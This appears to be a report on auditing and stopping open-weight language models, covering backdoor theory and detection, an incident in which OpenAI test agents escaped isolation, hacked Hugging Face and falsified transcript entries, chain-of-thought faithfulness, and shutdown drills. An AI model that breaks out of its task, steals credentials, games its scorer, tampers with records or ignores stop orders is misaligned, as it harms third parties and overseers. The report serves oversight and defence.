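The other result holds even if the tester has the weights and all the training data. The company tampers with the random numbers used in training but otherwise follows the agreed procedure exactly, and no efficient method can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and about hidden patterns in random graphs are hard to solve. Large language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the proofs do not cover the hospital's model. A weakness of this kind of backdoor is that anyone who sees one triggered input beside the original can learn to trigger it at will.

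Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers escape some kinds of test. They conclude that detecting backdoors is impossible, but their theorems are compatible with most real backdoors being easy to find. The theorems do imply that no test that only queries a classifier can prove that an untrusted trainer left it free of backdoors.

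Goldwasser and colleagues also consider remedies that don't require detecting the backdoor. A trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers, but most publishers of open weights do not release the training data, so outsiders have nothing to check such a proof against. The user could train the model further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the paper shows how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to the inputs can work if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

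### Why poisoned data favours the defender

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the training examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. The argument applies when the model learns the rule for recognising triggers only from which examples carry the attacker's chosen response.

The proof relies on the attacker's training procedure, which turned a set of labelled examples into a model that tells triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally good detector. If a rule were too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model couldn't have learned it either, and the attack would have failed.

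Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 trigger examples each time. The table shows how accurately the backdoored model and the defender's detector separated new triggers from other inputs, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Rule for recognising a trigger | Backdoored model | Defender's detector |
|---|---|---|
| The value at one secret position in a list of numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
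| A secret calculation over the whole list | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern in the choice of words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker never got a working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the hospital has only 300,000 clean requests. Kaneko notes that examples with the trigger come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident, while ordinary logs supply examples without it.

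The weights can partly make up for this. Kaneko also used an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers and checks which ones work. When the trigger was a combination of one or two strings, the examples it produced were as useful as those taken from the attacker's own specification. Combinations of three to eight strings took more examples, and most attempts with combinations of ten failed even with 10,000 examples.

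An auditor should therefore consider who might have planted the backdoor. If the suspect is an outsider who poisoned public text, the defender can hope to reconstruct the trigger. A dishonest publisher could edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and Kaneko's proof doesn't cover either case.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight language models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of the behaviour. It relies on three regularities that the company's researchers found in backdoored models:

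- *Attention.* When a prompt contains the trigger, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. If the attacker chose a fixed response, the output also becomes much less random.
- *Leaks.* Language models memorise some of their training data. Prompting a backdoored model with the special markers of its chat format often makes it reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, which can include the trigger.
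- *Fuzziness.* Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often works as well. In some models, a single token is enough.

Searching for a backdoor is much faster when its trigger is fuzzy, meaning that other words can also set it off. At a thousand prompts a second, trying all 201,088 tokens one at a time would take less than four minutes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful responses. But not every backdoor is fuzzy, and the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored similar-looking triggers.

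The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them against the three regularities, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) poisoned with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the backdoor instead made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

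These samples are small, so the true detection rate for similar backdoors could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 95 per cent. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 13 clean models. False alarms are easy to resolve, because the hospital can run the model with and without the suggested trigger and see whether its behaviour changes. Anyone else with the published file can repeat that test without trusting the hospital or Microsoft.

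A clean scan is harder to interpret. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a backdoor with a fixed response. If the scanner misses 12 per cent of such backdoors and never raises false alarms, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1 in 800. That is a substantial improvement for an inexpensive test, but it applies only to the kind of backdoor the scanner can find. Microsoft says its method may miss other types and recommends it as one defence among several. The models it tested had at most 14 billion parameters.

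*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise that backdoored models leak their triggers, using a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. A different method, based on the numbers inside the model, ranked that text second, between two strings of meaningless numbers. The text was an ordinary question about Harry Potter, which would have given an investigator a clue to the topic but would not have activated the backdoor.

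### Inspecting the model's internals

A model's activations can reveal a trigger when it arrives. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns these activations into a score. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes in 2024 that detected triggered behaviour in deliberately backdoored models. The examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The AUROC was over 99 per cent, so a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 times in 100.

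The AUROC does not determine how many false alarms the hospital would get. If the team set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of normal requests, it would flag about 3,000 a month, or 100 a day. If the trigger occurred once in a million requests, there would be 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger. A clinician could still check each day's flagged letters in under two hours, at a minute each, but would have to recognise what was wrong with the triggered letter.

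*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components. The researchers had planted triggers in the models, fixed sequences that made them switch from English to French or German. Some components separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. These components did not necessarily control the switch, though removing certain others could suppress it. The experiment shows that a backdoor can leave clear traces, but because the researchers already knew the triggers, it does not show that an auditor would know which traces to look for in an unfamiliar model.

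A probe that looks for signs of harmful requests might also miss one that contains a trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made it resemble a harmless one inside the model.

Some researchers try to remove backdoors without finding them. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove them in earlier work by Anthropic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from a specialised form of training that doesn't require knowledge of the trigger. But this training changes the weights, so the hospital's file would no longer match the published hash, and the auditor would need a new reference value. The training could also activate the backdoor if further training is the trigger.

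### What a log can supply

The scanner and the probes don't need logs, but they do need the weights, which the hospital has and customers of hosted models usually don't. Since the weights are public, an auditor can scan them without the hospital's help, and one good scan is useful to everyone who runs the same file.

An auditor who has both the log and the weights can recompute the activations, which the log doesn't contain, by feeding the logged prompts and drafts through the model. This would take a little over six hours for a month of requests. A probe could then look for triggers that had already arrived without anyone noticing a problem in the letters.

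For an agent, the log of its tool calls may be enough to detect a backdoor when it activates. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that makes an extra tool call, sending credentials to an attacker, when the system date is in 2026. Defences that inspect tool calls can catch this without the weights or the training data, because sending credentials to an unknown address is suspicious whatever caused it, unlike writing a subtly biased letter. However, the log would have contained no suspicious calls before 2026.

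Once someone has found a harmful letter, the log is the best source of evidence about the trigger, if it contains the full prompt. The auditor can re-run the request with half of the patient's notes removed, check whether the harmful behaviour persists, and keep halving the part that contains the trigger. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, about ten rounds would isolate a single-token trigger. The auditor could then search earlier requests for the same token, and any matches would be the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs. This method would not isolate a trigger that is a writing style or a set of strings spread across the notes, because removing either half might disable it.

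## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of logs

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI had recorded most of what the agents wrote and did, so the incident shows how useful logs can be during an attack and afterwards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released a 37-page account on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, released a 91-page analysis.

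Few operators are better placed to monitor their models than OpenAI was in this incident. It had trained the models and ran them itself, and it had their weights, long transcripts, network records and a security team. The hospital would have the weights and perhaps a request log.

### The test and the attack

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

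Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents began leaving messages for one another in software they shared, and some found a way onto the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

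### Which parts ran on other organisations' machines

OpenAI operated the models, but much of the incident took place elsewhere.

| Part of the incident | Where it ran | Who was in a position to record it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI |
| The message board | Software that OpenAI hosted on a managed cloud service | OpenAI |
| A base for the attack | Another organisation's application on Modal, a cloud platform | That organisation and Modal |
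| Storage for files and stolen credentials | A user's account at a company OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Organization 1 |
| The target | Hugging Face's production servers | Hugging Face |

OpenAI's transcripts contained the commands that agents sent, but most of the evidence of what those commands did was on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face analysed its own records and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

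Identifying the attacker took evidence from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from the account at Organization 1. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. An operator whose agent can reach the internet should expect some of the evidence to belong to other people, who may delete it or decline to share it.

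### Signals and responses

OpenAI had relevant data roughly two months before it understood what was happening. The table uses dates from OpenAI and the outside investigators to separate what the records contained from what people understood and did about it.

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | What people understood and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents had been leaving messages since 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May | An internal team noticed both kinds of activity. OpenAI describes no wider response |
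| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the shared software | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents made the software unavailable late on 4 July | Responders found the break-in on 5 July, took the software offline and revoked credentials. They brought up a rebuilt version, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
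| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not recognise the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
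| 20–21 July | OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day |

The public had even less information than OpenAI. As of 24 July, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

The obstacle was different each time. In May, a team saw the behaviour, but the information seems not to have reached the people who handle incidents. On 27 June, two weeks before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, responders had the right data and connected it to the right test, but judged that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders recognised that a server was compromised and rebuilt it competently, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see the significance of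 the agents' messages to one another. Agents set up a new message board less than three days after the rebuild.

Between 8 and 13 July, the data accumulated but did not lead OpenAI to discover the attack. OpenAI was monitoring some models' reasoning at the time, but it had concentrated on its employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests like this one. The alert that finally led to the discovery concerned a separate break-in at OpenAI itself. It came more than eight days after the first theft of data from Hugging Face and six days after that attack had ended. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the attack back to it.

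OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight, and it does not say how many false alarms the system raises. A page alone also would not have been enough, because staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Under a new rule that addresses this problem more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

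The hospital could fail in the same ways even with far less data. Its dose filter might flag a dangerous letter on Monday and send the warning to an inbox that nobody reads until Friday. An auditor who asked only whether the hospital monitors its model would get a truthful yes. A better request would be for the last ten alerts, with records of when each was raised, when someone read it, and what that person did.

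### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed terms with the company on 29 July and worked at its offices during three two-day visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the end of the first visit they had about 285, along with the full contents of the message board. OpenAI later estimated that those 285 transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every transcript that mentioned the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

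The larger set changed the findings and made them more complete. Wijk and colleagues learned only on their third visit that the agents had falsified some records. They found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. An earlier scan for deception had missed these entries. If the investigators had published after their first two days, as planned, their account of both the agents and the evidence would have been less accurate.

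### Checking whether the transcripts were complete

To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, they found the likely author but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. They could not trace the last message at all.

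The investigators concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it. A sample of 100 supports these figures only roughly. With one failure in 100, the true share of messages from agents in the set could be as low as about 95 per cent. With 93 exact matches, the share of actions recorded could plausibly be from 86 to 97 per cent. OpenAI repeated an earlier version of the test on a larger sample. The investigators also separately estimated how much activity was lost when agents' environments reset, and that estimate was consistent with their result.

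This is a good method for an auditor to copy because it compares records made by two different systems. At the hospital, an auditor could pick 100 letters from patients' files and look for each one in the request log. The test can't find activity that left no trace in either record. At OpenAI, the test started from messages on the main board, so it would have missed agents that only communicated elsewhere. The investigators found some communication on other platforms but believed it was a small share.

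Both sets of records also came from OpenAI. The investigators could not search its systems, and they relied on its word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. By this report's standard of verification, they verified much about the agents on the assumption that OpenAI was honest. They had no particular reason to doubt that, and concealing a large part of the incident would have been risky because Hugging Face held its own evidence. But a six-day review of records that OpenAI supplied is closer to the lower levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe than to an audit designed to detect deception by OpenAI.

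The agents were a more likely source of tampering. They had administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the board, because they saw several failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones, but they cannot rule it out. Wijk and colleagues could have checked if OpenAI had stored a hash of the board with someone else every hour.

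The two accounts also differ on how far the agents' tampering went. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The outside investigators found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The accounts may be describing different logs, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

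### Using a model to investigate itself

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million, the whole set would contain 6.5 billion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 37 years to read it. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified what they found and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

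GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it made serious errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

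A hospital with too many letters to read might also use a model to check them. The checker should be a different model from the one that wrote the letters, and staff should read the letters it flags and a random sample of those it passes. If they read only the flagged letters, they would find the checker's false alarms but not the errors it missed.

### Which conclusions are firm

The investigators do not give all their findings the same weight.

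| Finding | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinated on a large scale, and hundreds joined the attack | High, though the numbers are approximate | Messages that the investigators could trace to transcripts |
| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | High | Frequent statements to that effect in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts |
| No agent tried to alert a person | Fairly high | A search of all the transcripts, which found three to six agents that considered it |
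| Agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Moderate | Automatic classification that the investigators had no time to check closely |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks | Low to moderate | A search that could have missed a few much clearer cases |
| Why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July | Unknown | The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them |

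The findings about what the agents did are generally firmer than those about why they did it. One message is enough to show that an agent shared a password, and anyone with the record can check it. An investigator who wants to show why the agent shared it has to interpret what the agent wrote and decide whether to believe it.

### What recorded reasoning shows about motive

Many current models write out a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the model answers or acts. The transcripts in this case included the full chains of thought, and reading them corrected an obvious misunderstanding.

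Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the test was scored. Early reports said that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. They held these answers back because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have received full marks. Their false belief would have been very hard to discover from the network records alone.

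The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access to infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploration without a specific aim | 44 |
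| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents expressed an interest in the scorer, and nearly all in solutions too. When the classifier had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI's account and the investigators' are therefore closer than they first appear, and the difference between them depends partly on how the classifier, itself a model, sorted ambiguous text.

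The chains of thought are better evidence of what the agents had taken into account. In many of them, the agent noted that Hugging Face was outside the scope of its task. One agent acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An investigator can conclude that this agent had the restriction in its context and acted against it, without needing a theory of its motives. This is useful to a developer trying to prevent a repeat, because it suggests that stating the restriction more clearly might not have been enough.

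However, the reason an agent writes down may not be the one that determined its action. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a hospital could run itself, did so in 39 per cent.

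So even the better of the two failed about six times in ten to mention a reason that had demonstrably changed its answer. If the DeepSeek figure applied to OpenAI's agents, the 21 agents that mentioned helping others would imply that about 54 had that motive. Nobody has shown that it does. The experiment used short questions that a model can often answer without writing much, whereas an agent planning an attack over several days probably has to write down more of its plan to carry it out. The result is still a good reason not to treat an agent's failure to mention a motive as evidence that it had no such motive.

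A model's training also affects how reliable its reasoning is as evidence. The agents in this incident paid close attention to how their actions would look to a scorer, but the investigators found no sign that they adjusted their chains of thought with a scorer in mind. The investigators are not sure why, but mention one possibility: OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning, so the models may never have learned to make it look good. A model that had been rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning might produce it and still take the same actions as these agents.

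### Testing a motive by changing the conditions

The hint experiment suggests that removing the supposed reason for a behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour changes is a stronger method than reading the chain of thought. An investigator could run the same agents on tasks they can solve, or tell them that nobody will read their transcripts. If the agents then stopped breaking into other systems, that would support the explanation in their chains of thought.

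The outside investigators could not re-run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it removed the best means of testing what caused the attack. Re-running the model might also have helped confirm that it wrote the text in the transcripts, though not what its commands did on other machines.

OpenAI ran one such experiment itself, building a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It then replaced the instructions and surrounding software with those it uses in its products. The rate of attempts fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI calls this work preliminary, and no outsider has checked it.

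If the result holds up, it is reassuring about OpenAI's products, but it also shows that logs from one configuration are a poor guide to behaviour in another. Someone who had seen only the product logs might have concluded that the models hardly ever attack infrastructure, and would have been badly wrong about the July incident.

### How much access an auditor needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and activations or train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as documentation, code and data.

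METR had set out its own list (summarised by The Decoder) of what an investigation into an incident like this would need. The investigators at OpenAI had only some of the items on it.

| Access that METR recommends | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later |
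| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for the most thorough investigations | None |

This was enough to reconstruct what happened in one week of July, but not to find out how the models had come to behave this way, which the agreed terms excluded. The terms also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. There was reason to ask about a wider pattern, since METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies in a report that May.

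OpenAI searched its own training records and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs behind the research model. This is important evidence about the cause and helps explain the model's disposition, but for now it is supported only by OpenAI's own account.

An auditor at the hospital, by contrast, would have black-box and white-box access to an open-weight model without asking anyone, and could repeat an incident under as many different conditions as necessary. But the auditor would need the hospital's cooperation to see the log, the system prompt and the list of connected tools, and to talk to the staff who received the alerts. Neither the auditor nor the hospital would usually have the training data. To make a later investigation possible, a hospital should keep its old configurations as well as its logs. Otherwise, the auditor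 could run the same model with different instructions from those it had during the incident.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in their private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. OpenAI said this was to protect intellectual property. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

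The agreement did contain one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text disclosing it. The investigators wrote that it had not. A reader who trusts them can therefore rely on the published conclusions more than the list of restrictions might suggest, but the statement doesn't cover questions the investigators had agreed not to ask.

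A commenter on the forum LessWrong praised the investigators' work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* but called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and objected to the company taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents, and suggested that the law require such access after sufficiently serious incidents.

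Wijk and colleagues take a more favourable view. They say that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming, that the company twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out, and that the exercise sets an excellent precedent. They also acknowledge that they were under pressure, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, but that they stand by their conclusions.

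Both views can be right because they compare the investigation with different alternatives. As Platformer points out, OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail, and without the investigation the public would have had only OpenAI's account and whatever Hugging Face chose to release. The critic compares the investigation with one that OpenAI could not have limited. The difference matters most in cases that look worse for the operator than this one did, because an operator that expects an investigation to find serious misconduct can offer narrower terms or refuse one.

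## Stop controls and what a shutdown test proves

If the hospital's model only drafts letters, an administrator can stop it by ending the engine's process, and a draft left on a screen does nothing until a clinician sends it. Suppose the hospital turns the model into an agent that books follow-up visits in the appointment system and sends reminders through an outside text-message company. Twenty sessions run at once, each working through its own list of patients. Ending one process may no longer stop the whole agent, so a manager who reports that it is off may be right about only part of it.

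### What there is to stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Stopping the agent at one of these places can leave other parts of the system running. In most commercial deployments, several companies share control of these places, so they have to coordinate. The hospital controls nearly all of them, which makes its task easier, but it still needs to know what each kind of stop achieves.

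| What the hospital stops | Evidence that it stopped | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The engine logs a cancellation and generates no more tokens for it | The other 19 sessions, and any booking the request has already caused |
| The agent's tools and credentials | The appointment system refuses a test booking from the agent's account | Text generation, and reminders already waiting in the text-message company's queue |
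| The inference engine | The process is gone, its address refuses connections, and the graphics processor is idle | The agent's program, which may retry or call another model, and any jobs it has scheduled |
| The machine | Someone standing at the server sees that it is off, or an outside power meter reads zero | Jobs on other machines |
| Other copies of the weights | Nothing that covers every copy | Any copy that nobody has found |

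The best evidence that an agent has stopped usually comes from the systems it was acting on. If the engine process is no longer running, text generation has ended on that server, but staff have to check the appointment system to find out whether bookings have stopped too. The text-message company's records are even better evidence for an auditor who distrusts the hospital, because the hospital's administrator cannot edit them.

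Some of these checks are easy to get wrong. Changing a password often leaves existing log-ins working until they expire, so the test booking should use a session that was already open. A supervising program may restart a stopped engine within seconds, so someone should check again after a few minutes. Cutting the power is the surest way to halt the machine but, as Perez notes, it can corrupt the logs that investigators will need. In most emergencies the hospital should therefore withdraw the agent's credentials first, which cuts off its access to patients while leaving the engine and its logs in place for copying.

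The last row of the table has no good answer. The hospital can search its own servers for a file with the same hash, but a compressed or further-trained copy would have a different hash, and the search would not cover a copy on a contractor's laptop. Regulators have the same difficulty. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, to delete models it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. According to Perez, the order required the company to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The threat of prosecution gives a company a strong reason to tell the truth, but the regulator still has only the company's statement as evidence.

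### Why Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a method of getting around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter to block the method and restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

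Anthropic could stop the service because it hosted the model. It didn't need to find the users or ask them to delete anything, and anyone who sent a request could see that the service had stopped. People kept the outputs they had already received, and the shutdown didn't reverse the effects of anything they had done with them.

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same order three days later would have achieved much less. The company could have taken down its own download page and asked other sites to do the same, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already saved. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes the risks from open-weight models as spreading internationally and irreversibly after release. The definitions in California's S.B. 1047, which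 the governor vetoed in 2024, reflected this limit. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the model and derivatives that the developer controlled, so the requirement would not have covered the hospital's copy.

Another advantage of local deployment is that nobody outside the hospital can take away a model overnight once its weights are downloaded. A hospital that had built its appointment agent on Fable 5 would have lost it on 12 June because of a dispute it had no part in. However, a hospital running a downloaded model can't rely on an outsider to stop it in an emergency, so it has to watch for warnings about the model and act on them itself.

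### Keeping the control outside the model

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest way to stop it, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) and other studies have found that some models do not always comply. A stop control should therefore work whether or not the model cooperates.

This is easier than it may sound, because a model only produces text. When the hospital's agent books an appointment, the model writes a request, and an ordinary program with access to the appointment system carries it out. Perez argues that a halt should be imposed on this program, since conventional measures such as revoking a credential or cutting a connection work on it whatever the model writes. The agent must not be able to undo these measures. If its account can create new accounts, revoking one password may achieve little.

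Models can also follow shutdown orders too readily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A control outside the model can check who is giving the order before it takes effect.

### Designing a drill

In a shutdown drill, someone triggers the stop control and others measure what happens. Before running one, the hospital has to decide who may stop the agent, on what signal, how fast it must halt, what condition the halt should leave things in, what evidence staff must keep, and who may restart the agent.

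Perez compares two older approaches to deciding who may stop a machine. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. A chemical plant needs trained operators, because an abrupt halt can cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. After a refinery fire in 2012, California combined the two approaches by letting any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The hospital could let any member of staff suspend the agent's access to its tools, rather than only recommend it, because a mistaken suspension would only delay some reminders. Only the on-call administrator would be allowed to stop the engine or the machine, because other departments may be using them.

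Staff also need signals they can recognise at three in the morning, such as more than 30 cancelled appointments in a minute, a booking for a patient whom no doctor has referred, or a call from a clinician. The hospital should also set a deadline for deciding, and staff should suspend the agent if they have not shown by then that the alarm is false. OpenAI's new 30-minute deadline would be too long here, because 20 sessions each acting every two seconds would take 18,000 more actions in that time.

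The safe state needs the most thought. Suppose a session moves a patient's appointment by cancelling the old slot and then booking a new one. If the stop comes between those steps, the patient has no appointment and nobody knows it. A better stop lets each session finish its current move but not start another, with a hard cut-off after, say, 30 seconds. Machinery safety standards similarly distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first. For the hospital, a safe state could mean that every patient has either the old appointment or the new one, that staff have a list of any exceptions, and that the clinic can take bookings by telephone.

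Before restarting anything, staff should copy the evidence to another machine, because a restart may overwrite some of it. This evidence includes the logs, the system prompt, the list of connected tools, the hash of the weights and the queue of unfinished jobs.

The hospital needs separate rules for restarting the agent. It should name someone to authorise the restart, preferably not the manager whose targets depend on the agent, and require an explanation of what went wrong. It could then run one session for a day, then five sessions, then all twenty. Anthropic also brought back Fable 5 in stages, after the government had checked the new filter.

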